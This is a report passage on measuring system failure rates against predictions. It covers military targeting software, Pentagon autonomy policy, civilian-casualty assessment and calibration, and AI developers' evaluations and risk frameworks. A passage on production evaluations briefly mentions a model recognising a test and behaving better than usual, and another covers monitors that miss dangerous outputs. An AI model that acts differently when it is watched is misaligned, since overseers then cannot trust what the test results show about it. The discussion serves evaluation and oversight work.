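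A system can exceed its error limit in use even if its error rate in each condition stays the same. Suppose a recognition program misidentifies 2 percent of vehicles in clear weather and 30 percent in snow. If 5 percent of the test images show snow, the overall error rate in testing is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 percent. If an army then uses the program where it snows half the time, the rate rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 16 percent.

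With a limit of 5 percent, the program passes the test easily but, once deployed, makes more than three times as many errors as the limit allows. Its overall error rate is 2 + 28s percent, where s is the share of uses in snow, so it exceeds the limit whenever more than about 11 percent of uses are in snow.

The mix in the test also affects what the developer chooses to improve.

| Version of the program | Errors in clear weather | Errors in snow | Test with 5 percent snow | Use with 50 percent snow |
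|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 percent | 30 percent | 3.4 percent | 16 percent |
| Half the errors in clear weather | 1 percent | 30 percent | 2.5 percent | 15.5 percent |
| Half the errors in snow | 2 percent | 15 percent | 2.7 percent | 8.5 percent |

A developer that wants the best test score would focus on the system's performance in clear weather, which would barely help the army. Focusing on performance in snow would nearly halve the errors in the field but produce a slightly worse test score.

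When only the mix of conditions changes, anyone who knows the error rate in each condition can recalculate the overall rate. This doesn't work for conditions that the test left out. If the army moves to a desert and the test included no dust storms, the developer has no error rate for dust storms to use in the calculation.

### Reporting by condition

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate error rate for each condition and apply the limit to each one. An overall result can hide how little testers know about the rarer conditions. If 5 percent of the images in a 299-image test show snow, testers have only about 15 snow images. Even if the program makes no mistakes, 15 images are too few to rule out an 18 percent error rate in snow.

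Testing every combination of conditions takes many trials. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, three times of day and four camera angles make 240 combinations. At 299 trials each, the developer needs nearly 72,000 trials to support a 1 percent limit in all of them. Testing more combinations also gives the program more chances to pass by luck. If its true error rate were exactly 1 percent in all 240 combinations, it would still pass in about 12 of them.

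Testers can save effort by concentrating on the conditions where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. For targeting software, that might mean testing in crowded streets at dusk before testing in empty desert at noon. Testers should choose the categories of conditions before seeing any results, because a developer can almost always divide the data in a way that hides a bad result.

### Trying to make the system fail

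In an adversarial trial, a team looks for conditions that make the system fail. They might jam the signal, paint a truck to look like a tank, or give the dosing program records with the units missing. A few weeks of this can reveal a weakness that thousands of ordinary trials would not.

The result is a list of failures, not an error rate. If the team breaks the system in 40 out of 100 attempts, users won't necessarily see failures 40 percent of the time, because the team chose the hardest cases. If the team finds no failures, the system may be robust, or the team may have lacked time or imagination. The trial report should therefore state how many people took part, how long they had, and what equipment and knowledge of the system they were given. A commander can then compare a finding such as "four engineers with commercial jammers found no failure in two weeks" with the enemy's capabilities.

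A test team works against the system as it exists on the day of the test, but real opponents keep learning for as long as the system is in use. Trials therefore have to continue after deployment and reflect what opponents are actually doing.

### Stating the conditions and noticing departures

A developer that can't test every condition can still state which conditions its evidence covers. The approval for the recognition program might limit its use to clear weather, daylight and cameras between 30 and 60 degrees above the horizon, and the army would need a new approval for anything else. Similarly, under the 2015 damage method, a low estimate for a strike applied only to the weapon, fuse and time of day on which it was based.

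Such a statement works well when users can easily tell whether they are outside the conditions. A crew knows when it is snowing, but may not know that an intelligence centre has switched to a different sensor or that a supplier has changed how the images are compressed. Commanders may also ignore the statement when they are in a hurry, as CNN's sources say they did with the warnings in the target databases before Minab.

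Software can compare each new case with the test data and pass unfamiliar ones to a person. Suppose it flags 90 percent of snow images and wrongly flags 5 percent of clear ones. Among 1,000 images from the half-snow region, it flags 450 of the 500 with snow and 25 of the 500 without. The program handles the other 525 alone and gets about 25 wrong (30 percent of the 50 snow images and 2 percent of the 475 clear ones). Its error rate is 4.7 percent, just under the 5 percent limit.

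The drawback is that people now have to examine 475 of every 1,000 images, compared with about 93 on the test's mix of weather. An army that hired analysts based on the test would have about a fifth of the number it needs, and overworked analysts may start approving flagged images without looking at them properly. Commanders should decide in advance what happens when the queue is too long, and the safe choice is for the system to stop making recommendations.

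A detector may also miss conditions it was not designed for. One designed for snow may not react to dust, and the Air Force program shows why a system's confidence in its own answers is a poor substitute for a detector. The 4.7 percent figure also assumes that the program does no worse on the snow images the detector misses than on other snow images. If the missed images are the most misleading ones, the true error rate will be higher.

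### Releasing in stages

With a staged release, the developer starts with a few closely supervised uses and expands only if they go well. In the hospital, pharmacists might check every dose for the first 300 prescriptions, then for the next 3,000. If the program makes no dangerous mistakes, these stages support limits of about 1 percent and 1 in 1,000. They don't support a limit of 5 in a million, but unlike laboratory tests, they use real cases from the wards where the hospital will use the program.

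An army can do something similar by running targeting software without acting on its recommendations, while analysts compare them with their own. This puts nobody at risk and would reveal a problem with snow as soon as it snowed, but it wouldn't show how an enemy will respond, because an enemy has no reason to adapt to software that hasn't yet affected the fighting. Excalibur shells worked well at first in Ukraine, so a release that expanded after four good weeks could have reached full scale just as the shells stopped working.

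The time of year also affects what a staged release tests. If an army introduces a program in May and expands its use in August, the program has not been tested in snow. Similarly, a hospital that starts in summer has not seen how its program handles a winter flu outbreak. Each stage should last long enough to include the conditions that most worry the developer, or the approval should exclude those conditions until the system has been tested in them. Later changes can still make the evidence out of date, so monitoring has to continue after full release.

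### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on testing autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and sets lighter requirements for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected.

Before the military fields an autonomous weapon, testers have to assess it under realistic conditions, including attempts an adversary might make to defeat it. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request an operator's input. Three senior officials have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. They must also confirm that someone will watch for changes in the environment, the data and the way troops use the weapon.

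Under the directive, distribution shift is a reason to withdraw approval. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. This is the rule most worth copying for civilian AI. Approval of a medical system, for example, should lapse when the patients or the setting change, even if the developer hasn't changed the software.

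The directive's definition of failure is also broader than the one implied by the damage estimates. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense counts jamming, decoys, human error and unexpected battlefield situations as possible causes of failure, whereas the damage estimates don't cover jammed shells.

The directive asks for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, and for testing in proportion to the consequences of a mistake, but it doesn't say whether this means 29 trials or 30,000. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't state any. One figure for all weapons would make little sense, since an interceptor that shoots down missiles at sea differs greatly from a drone over a city. The officials could still require each programme to state its own limit before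 testing begins, so that they can't decide what counts as sufficient after seeing the results.

The senior review has large exceptions. Weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator don't need it, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. Software that only recommends targets to an officer would probably not need it either, even if the officer spends just 20 seconds on each one. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

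Two of the requirements are also hard to meet together. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon when conditions change, and they must test later changes to check that critical safety features still work. If countermeasures appear every few weeks, developers will want to release software just as often. At 299 trials for each version, a new version every two weeks would need more than 20 trials a day. Simulations could supply many of these trials, but only for conditions that somebody has thought to simulate.

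### The 2026 revision and the test office

These rules may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September, and the update was still pending when Just Security discussed it that summer. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up military use of AI, but it also calls for standard test methods and for plans to include an AI test range.

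According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, add testing criteria, and require ways for operators to supervise and stop the weapons. The House committee's less detailed version would mainly require the Pentagon to update the directive. In the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

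The Senate committee would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

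The armed services run most tests themselves, so a smaller DOT&E doesn't necessarily mean fewer trials. The office provides an outside check by approving the test plans for major weapons and judging whether the conditions were realistic. The service that wants the weapon has less reason to question them. If Hegseth is right about redundancy, the office may still manage these checks with half the staff. But the 2023 directive gives it many duties for autonomous weapons, from setting standards for realistic tests to deciding what data to collect after fielding, and the Senate draft would add more.

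A civilian regulator with few staff can let the developer run the trials and count the errors, as long as the regulator can inspect the records. But the regulator should choose the test conditions, because a developer could leave out difficult ones, such as snow.

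## Checking estimates against what happened

Monitoring a system after release is useful only if somebody finds the failures and compares them with the prediction. The US military has predicted civilian harm for thousands of strikes, but it reviews strikes mainly to see whether the weapon destroyed the target. There is no public evidence that it has ever systematically compared civilian deaths with its analysts' estimates.

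### Two kinds of post-strike assessment

Post-strike assessment means examining what a weapon hit and whom it harmed. The US military divides this work between two processes.

Combat assessment deals mainly with the target. A Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, CJCSI 3162.02A, sets out its rules, and the Department of War Inspector General (2026) lists a September 2024 interim notice that supplements the instruction. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, published in August 2022, names three products of a combat assessment. A battle damage assessment covers the state of the target, a munitions effectiveness assessment covers how well the weapon worked, and a collateral damage assessment covers what else the attack damaged. Analysts make the collateral damage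 assessment after the strike, separately from the estimate they make beforehand.

A civilian harm assessment is a separate inquiry, which usually starts when somebody reports a death or injury. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A report arrives from troops, journalists, relatives, social media or an aid group. A specialist cell checks that it gives a date, time and place, and asks the source for anything missing.
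2. The cell searches for US operations near that place and time. If it finds none, it may recommend going no further.
3. A unit that was not directly involved in the strike gathers planning records, video, intelligence, news reports and witness accounts.
4. The unit decides whether US forces more likely than not caused civilian casualties.
5. The commander approves the result, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation. New information can reopen the case later.

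The search for US operations depends on the accuracy of the strike log. If a crew recorded the wrong coordinates, the search can miss the strike, and the assessment of a true report can stop there. A strike that nobody reports may never be assessed for civilian harm.

The Department of War gives six purposes for these assessments, including identifying causes and learning from them, but checking the casualty estimate is not one of the six. Assessors may look at planning data, which could contain the estimate, but the published steps don't include recording how far the estimate was from the result.

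### What "more likely than not" does to a count

The Department of War says that a report meets the standard if there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and no greater reason to believe that they didn't. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to acknowledge a particular family's loss, but less suitable for counting how many civilians were harmed.

Suppose assessors have 50 reports that are each 80 percent likely to be true, and 100 that are each 30 percent likely. Under the standard, they accept the 50 and reject the 100, so the official count is 50, but the expected number of true reports is 50 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.3 = 70. Even when assessors judge the likelihood of every report correctly, the count will be too low if most of the evidence is weak and too high if most reports are 60 percent likely.

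A military could keep the standard for individual cases and also publish the sum of the probabilities. Assessors would then have to record a probability for each report, which would also let others check their judgement.

### Under 1 percent, or one in five

Gregory McNeal, an American law professor who has studied the US method, reported that fewer than 1 percent of pre-planned strikes caused collateral damage. The figure comes from the military's own data, so it can include only harm the military knew about.

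For *The Uncounted*, published in the New York Times Magazine in 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and interviewed survivors and witnesses. They then examined all 103 strikes in three areas that the Islamic State had held, and found that about one in five had killed a civilian. At the time, the US-led coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or fewer than one in 150.

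| Source | Strikes covered | How it learned of harm | Share with civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNeal | Pre-planned US strikes | Military data | Under 1 percent |
| The coalition | More than 14,000 in Iraq | Its own reviews | About 0.6 percent |
| Khan and Gopal | 103 in three areas of northern Iraq | Site visits and interviews | About 20 percent |

McNeal's figure covers only pre-planned strikes, which allow time for a full estimate. A strike called in to help troops under fire gets less analysis, so it may well be more dangerous.

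The two rates also cover different places. Khan and Gopal worked in populated areas, while many of the coalition's 14,000 strikes hit roads, oil sites and open country. If a quarter of the strikes were in similar populated areas and harmed civilians 20 percent of the time, and the rest did so 2 percent of the time, the overall rate would be 6.5 percent. Geography could therefore explain much of the gap, but on these assumptions the true rate would still be ten times the coalition's.

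Chance explains little of it, because a result of one in five across 103 strikes is compatible with a true rate of roughly 14 to 29 percent for such places.

Interviews can also be wrong, since relatives may describe a fighter as a civilian or blame the wrong air force. But nearly all the deaths that Khan and Gopal recorded would have to be such mistakes to bring 20 percent down to 0.6 percent. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because Khan and Gopal went to every site in their three areas, while the coalition mostly assessed the cases that came to its attention.

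The RAND Corporation and CNA, two research organisations that work for the US government, reviewed the military's procedures in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022). They concluded that the department was not adequately organised, trained or equipped to deal with civilian harm. They also noted that people sometimes treat finding out about harm afterwards as secondary to preventing it, but argued that finding out deserves attention because it lets forces learn from their mistakes. Their review supports the view that the military misses cases, but gives no figure for how many.

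### When reviewers find one case in five

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strikes harm civilians and that reviewers find a fifth of those cases. They report 20, so the apparent rate is 2 percent and the true rate is 10 percent. In general, if reviewers accept no false reports:

apparent rate = true rate × share of cases found

A safe campaign with careful reviewers and a dangerous one with careless reviewers can have the same apparent rate. Among 1,000 strikes, a 2 percent rate could mean that 20 caused harm and reviewers found them all, or that 200 did and reviewers found a tenth of them.

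Changes over time can mislead in the same way. If a force employs fewer reviewers and they find a tenth of the cases of harm instead of a fifth, the apparent rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent even though the strikes are as harmful as before. A commander could in good faith present this as progress. A force that starts to look harder for harm will seem to become more dangerous.

Some kinds of cases are also more likely to be missed than others. Overhead video can show a person walking across a yard but usually not a family inside a house. Journalists are more likely to hear about a strike that kills 80 people than one that kills two, and more likely to reach a city than a village. Reviewers therefore tend to find cases that are large, visible and easy to reach, and a force that draws its lessons only from these will learn little about people indoors.

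### Has anyone calibrated the estimates?

A set of forecasts is calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. If analysts give each of 200 strikes a 5 percent chance of killing a civilian, about 10 should kill one. In 2018, Larry Lewis, a CNA analyst who had studied civilian casualties for the US military, and a co-author wrote that nobody had calibrated the US estimation process against real outcomes. Garlasco, the former targeting official, made much the same complaint about the casualty cut-off.

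Calibration should appeal to both commanders and their critics. Defense Daily quotes an argument that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act, while recalibration could also fix cases in which the military is "systematically underestimating likely civilian casualties".

The 2022 action plan came close to making this possible. The Department of Defense acknowledged that it had never kept a comprehensive database of civilian harm, and planned one that would hold operational data on strikes whether or not anyone had reported harm. Commands also had to store their combat assessments, including those of collateral damage. With both sets of records, an analyst could have compared casualty estimates with results and picked strikes with no reported harm for checking. But none of the plan's actions on targeting, data or assessments required that comparison.

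The database never came into use. According to the Department of War Inspector General, the Army had aimed for a first version by October 2025, but users found it unusable in testing and the Army then stopped paying for it.

The Joint Chiefs issued an instruction on civilian harm, CJCSI 5840.01, in July 2024, but the Inspector General found that it lacked the minimum standards the plan had called for, such as a list of questions every assessment should answer and sources it should consider. If one command records the number of people in a building and another records only whether anyone died, nobody can combine their results to test the population tables.

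The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that express certainty. The Joint Staff put common terms into its doctrine but did not set the level of confidence an officer needs to declare a target positively identified. It told the Inspector General that the plan had not required this. Either way, the omission matters for calibration, because if one officer uses "high confidence" for anything above 70 percent and another for anything above 95, nobody can say how often such judgements should be correct.

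In March 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, recommended goals and measures to show whether the plan was having an effect. The department rejected the recommendation, according to the Inspector General.

No public evidence shows that anyone has calibrated the estimates since 2018, though a classified study might have done so. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) mentions a classified study of the 2025 campaign in Yemen, which drew lessons from interviews with the staff involved. That study would not count as calibration, because interviews can reveal why an estimate was wrong but not how often estimates are wrong.

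### Fewer people to look

The 2022 plan created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise the rest of the military on civilian harm. The center had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that September. By the Department of War's own figures, this is a reduction of more than three-quarters, though the department calls it approximately two-thirds.

The cuts went beyond that office. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating the centre or cutting it heavily, and the Army also proposed abolishing the action plan. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but commands had already acted as if a decision had been made. An official at one regional or specialist command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The committee overseeing the plan had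 stopped meeting in December 2024.

In May 2026, the Inspector General reported that the department had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives by its deadline. The cuts were only partly to blame, because slow hiring and weak oversight had already caused delays. The Joint Staff disputed several of these findings, including the criticism of oversight, and said components still met their legal duties. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, pointed out that the centre still had full-time staff, as the law requires, and saw no need for a new plan to ensure compliance. He said the centre and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities, and that a review of the policy would finish by the end of 2026.

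Officials on the Joint Staff and in the commands told the Inspector General that the cuts raised the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. Their programme was losing money when they made this prediction, and official casualty counts may never show whether it was right, because fewer reviewers will probably find a smaller share of the harm.

### The Pentagon's count for 2025

The Department of War counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured by US operations in 2025, all in three air strikes on Yemen.

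| Date | Place | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April | Near Saada | 68 | 47 |

The department's written account of the strike near Saada gives 47 killed and 68 injured, instead of the 68 killed and 47 injured in the table, though its totals match the table's. Anyone comparing casualty estimates with results would have to settle which figures are right.

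Nobody from the unit involved visited the sites or interviewed witnesses, because the area was contested. Assessors used intelligence, imagery and public sources instead. The count will probably grow, since on 1 February 2026 the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen that non-governmental organisations had reported.

Some corrections take years. The same report adds eight deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018, and a teenage boy killed in Somalia that April. The military had already acknowledged that the Somalia strike killed a woman and a child. It reexamined the strike after civil society groups sent it new information, and reviewers used new methods to examine the old video. Anyone who scored the military's 2018 estimates a year later would have treated the operation in Iraq as harmless to civilians.

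The count also depends on who qualifies as a civilian. In 2025, US forces began strikes in the Western Hemisphere on people the department calls "narco-terrorists", and the department counted no civilian casualties there. If forces wrongly classify someone as a legitimate target and the assessor repeats that decision, the figures will not show the error.

The report does not give the number of strikes, so readers cannot work out a rate. It also omits the casualty estimates for the three strikes in Yemen. Without those estimates, readers cannot tell whether to ask why planners considered about 80 expected deaths at Ras Isa acceptable, or what went wrong with an estimate of none.

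### What the AI assistant does

The protection centre also built a prototype AI assistant, which might seem to make up for some of the lost staff. It connects an Army AI platform to the centre's guidance and helps officers analyse data about the people, buildings and services in an area. The Department of War says that in an exercise the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate this information by 97 percent, enough to reduce a ten-hour check to 18 minutes.

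The assistant does not assess reports of civilian harm. It could improve an estimate before a strike, for example by pointing out a clinic that planners had missed. But the department reports only how much time the assistant saved, not how often the validated information was correct. Approving a wrong population figure in 18 minutes instead of ten hours does not improve the casualty estimate.

A study that the centre commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, recommends AI for analysing data in civilian harm assessments. It suggests that in a large war, commands may have to assess harm for a whole area instead of incident by incident. An AI system that sorted thousands of reports could help a small staff a great deal. The military could test the system on old reports that investigators had firmly resolved, and count the true reports it rejects and the false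 ones it accepts. The test should include cases that came to light only after several years, because a system trained on the original decisions would learn to miss such cases.

### Checking strikes at random

A force can estimate how many cases its reviewers miss by sending investigators to strikes that nobody has complained about. In the earlier example, reviewers found harm in 20 of 1,000 strikes. Suppose investigators choose 100 of the other 980 at random and find harm in eight. At that rate, about 78 of the 980 strikes caused harm (980 × 0.08), which brings the estimated total to 98, or nearly 10 percent of the 1,000 strikes.

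Finding eight cases in 100 visits is compatible with a true share of about 4 to 15 percent, so the total could be from 60 to 167. Even 60 is three times the number reviewers found. A hundred visits would therefore be enough to show that the official rate was badly wrong, but not to measure the error precisely.

The sample has to be random, because investigators who visit only safe areas, or only places where families have complained, can't apply the result to other strikes. They could choose more sites in towns, where harm is more likely, as long as they calculate separate rates for towns and open country before combining them.

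Investigators will be unable to reach some sites, as in Yemen. Suppose they can reach 70 of the 100 and find harm at five. If none of the other 30 strikes caused harm, the share is 5 percent, and if all of them did, it is 35 percent. Telephone interviews and satellite images can narrow that range. Investigators who leave out the 30 without comment are assuming that inaccessible places are like accessible ones, although places are often inaccessible because of heavy fighting.

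### Comparing two lists

Outside records offer a cheaper correction. If the military and an independent group each compile a list of harmful strikes, the overlap shows how much each is missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The formula is:

estimated total = military's list × outside list ÷ number on both lists

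Suppose the military lists 20 harmful strikes and the outside group lists 40, with eight on both lists. The military has found eight of the group's 40, or a fifth. If its 20 are also a fifth of all harmful strikes, the total is 100.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a strike's chance of being on the other. That is rarely true, because a strike that kills dozens tends to appear on both. If this puts 16 cases on both lists, the formula gives a total of 50, half the true number. Estimating large and small incidents separately reduces this error, but it doesn't help with deaths that neither list could easily include, such as those of a family with no surviving relatives in an area with no telephone signal.

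Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If analysts fail to recognise that four of the eight shared cases are the same strikes, because the dates or village names differ, the formula gives 200. Precise public strike logs would prevent many of these mistakes. False reports on the outside group's list also raise the estimate, so that list has to be accurate. The military and groups such as Airwars use different tests for accepting a report, so analysts would first need to apply one test to both lists.

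### Scoring the estimates

Scoring the estimates is simple once analysts have a fair count of the harm. They group past strikes by the predicted chance of harm and compare each group's prediction with what happened. The invented figures below use the same 1,000 strikes, of which 100 harmed civilians.

| Predicted chance of harm | Strikes | Harmful strikes predicted | True number | Number that reviewers found |
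|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 600 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 percent | 300 | 15 | 35 | 7 |
| 20 percent | 100 | 20 | 35 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 41 | 100 | 20 |

Compared with the true numbers, the predictions were far too low, especially for the strikes that looked safest. But reviewers found only a fifth of the cases in each group. Compared with the reviewers' counts, the predictions for the safest strikes appear exactly right and the others too cautious. Calibrating on biased records can therefore be worse than not calibrating, because a force that relied on these counts would lower its estimates when it should more than double them.

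The predictions in the table still have some value because they rank the groups correctly. Strikes with a 20 percent prediction were seven times as likely to cause harm as those with a 1 percent prediction. The casualty cut-off depends on separating dangerous strikes from safe ones in this way, and recalibration can correct the predicted percentages without changing their order.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. A lower score is better. On the true numbers, these predictions score 0.087. Correcting them to the actual rates of 5, 12 and 35 percent would give 0.082, and predicting 10 percent for every strike would give 0.090. The three scores are close because most strikes harm nobody whatever the analyst predicts, so for rare events the table is much more informative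 than the score.

The US method gives a number of casualties at Level 5 and only a rating of "low" at the earlier levels, so analysts would need to check the two kinds of estimate differently. For Level 5, they could compare total estimated casualties with total deaths and injuries, and also count how often a strike's casualties exceeded its estimate. They would need both checks because a single disaster like those in Mosul and Hawija could push total casualties far above the total estimate even if every other estimate were good. For the earlier levels, they could report how often a strike rated "low" injured anyone.

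Scoring should also separate the causes of error. If a strike killed six people when the estimate was two, the building may have held more people than the population table assumed, the blast may have reached beyond the estimated radius, or the target may have been wrong. Only the first two errors require changing the estimation method.

Records of completed strikes can also misrepresent the accuracy of estimates, because the strikes that commanders approve are not typical of those that analysts assess. Suppose that a strike on any building in a district would cause eight casualties, and that analysts' estimates are 4, 8 or 12 with equal probability, so the average estimate is correct. With a cut-off of 5, a commander can approve only the strikes with an estimate of 4, and each of them causes eight casualties. Judged by completed strikes alone, analysts would appear to underestimate casualties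 by half, although their method has no overall bias.

Raising all the estimates in response would make them too high for the buildings that commanders chose not to strike. It would be better to reduce the scatter in the estimates, for instance by counting the residents. To see the full pattern of errors, analysts should also check how many people were in a random sample of buildings that nobody bombed. Checking these buildings is safer than visiting a strike site, and drones or a later census might provide the counts.

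### Predicted and observed failure rates for AI

AI developers can record nearly everything a system does, which gives them an advantage over the military. They can also rerun an old conversation with a new model, while the military can't repeat a strike with a different bomb.

In December 2025, OpenAI described its production evaluations, which predict how often a new model will fail on the kinds of requests people really make. The company takes past conversations between users and an earlier model, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and checks the replies for unwanted behaviour. The new model should also be less likely to recognise such a conversation as a test and behave better than usual. After release, the company can measure the same behaviour in live use and compare the result with the prediction.

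Old conversations are still an imperfect guide to new ones. Users give a more capable model harder tasks and respond to what it writes, so its conversations come to differ from those in the test. Rerunning a single reply also misses failures that build up over a long task.

Medicine offers an example of a large gap between predicted and actual performance. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They tested a program from the software company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. According to Epic's own documents, the program had a 76 to 83 percent chance of giving a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Wong and colleagues found a 63 percent chance, while guessing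 would give 50 percent. The program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays.

The program is old and much simpler than a language model, so those numbers are weak evidence about current systems. Wong and colleagues' method for finding the gap is still a good example, because they checked every stay in the period, including those without an alert. A hospital that reviewed only the alerts would have found the false alarms but not the patients the program missed.

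Developers also face the detection problem, and it is often harder for them because failures are rarer. Suppose a developer correctly predicts that 50 of 100,000 conversations will contain a dangerous answer. An automatic monitor catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 100 harmless conversations. If the developer counts every flag as a failure, it will report 130, more than twice the true number. If staff read the flagged conversations, they will confirm only 30 and may wrongly conclude that the model did better than predicted.

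Random checks work less well here than for air strikes. The 20 missed failures are among nearly 100,000 unflagged conversations, so staff would have to read about 15,000 chosen at random to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. They could instead focus on conversations that the monitor scored as slightly suspicious, and read a smaller random sample of the rest.

Another way to measure detection is to plant failures. A hospital could put 50 wrong doses into the pharmacists' review queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients. If the pharmacists catch 40, they probably catch about 80 percent of similar real errors. The planted doses need to be as hard to notice as real mistakes, or the hospital will overestimate how many errors its pharmacists catch.

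The detection rate then determines how many reports should cause concern. Suppose hospitals use the dosing program for 2 million prescriptions a year and the developer predicts 5 dangerous overdoses per million, or 10 a year. If staff detect half of them, they should report about five. If both the prediction and the detection rate are right, ten or more reports would arrive in only about 3 percent of years, so that many would be strong evidence that the developer's prediction was too low. If the hospitals ignored the detection rate and compared reports directly with the predicted 10 overdoses, they would need about 17 reports for similarly strong evidence, by which time around 34 patients would have received a dangerous dose.

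Logs also leave out what happened after the system acted. A chatbot's developer can see that it gave bad advice about a medicine, but not whether the user took the medicine. A hospital can connect the dose to the patient's later blood tests, so it can count harm much better than the developer can. The two need to share their records, and each case needs to include the software version, because an update could otherwise double the failure rate while barely changing the average over all versions.

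## Writing a risk threshold for an AI system

A developer can compare predicted harm with actual harm only if it wrote down a prediction and a limit before release. The main frameworks for advanced AI models don't require either to be a number.

### What current thresholds measure

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A company that signs must define tiers for each serious risk, justify which tiers it accepts, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable.

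Companies also publish their own frameworks, and two of the best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares OpenAI's framework and an earlier version of Anthropic's with the code and with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. The table adds two standards for cars.

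| Framework | What the threshold describes | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Tiers that each developer defines, based on what its model can do | Optional |
| Anthropic | Dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | A few, but no probability of harm |
| OpenAI | "High" ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" ability could open new ones | A definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but no probability |
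| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a higher risk of severe harm | No probability of harm |
| Engineering target for road vehicles | Failures per driving hour | 1 in 100 million |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | None |

The EU code lets a developer express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a cell in a grid such as "unlikely" by "high", or as ranges of percentages and euros. In practice, companies usually compare test results with capability thresholds instead of estimating the actual risk, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

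A capability threshold describes what a model could help somebody do, not how often harm will follow. A model that could help build a weapon but reliably refuses may be less dangerous than a weaker model with no safeguards. Analysts made a similar substitution at Level 4 of the US collateral damage method, where they used structural damage to estimate injuries. A substitute measure is only as reliable as the evidence that it predicts harm, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check capability thresholds against.

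Reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra did meet that level. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and continued preparing the release. The threshold triggered precautions, but people still had to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

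### Why the frameworks use words

Anthropic's stated reason is that AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its experience supports this. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had passed the threshold for automating AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". An early version of its policy also called for a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods.

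This is a good reason not to fix the tests years ahead, but a weaker reason not to state an acceptable probability of harm, because people can decide how much risk they will accept before they know how to measure it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that tiers based on expected harm force people to make that decision. A company that states a probability may present a guess as a measurement, but it can reduce that danger by publishing a range and the reasoning behind it.

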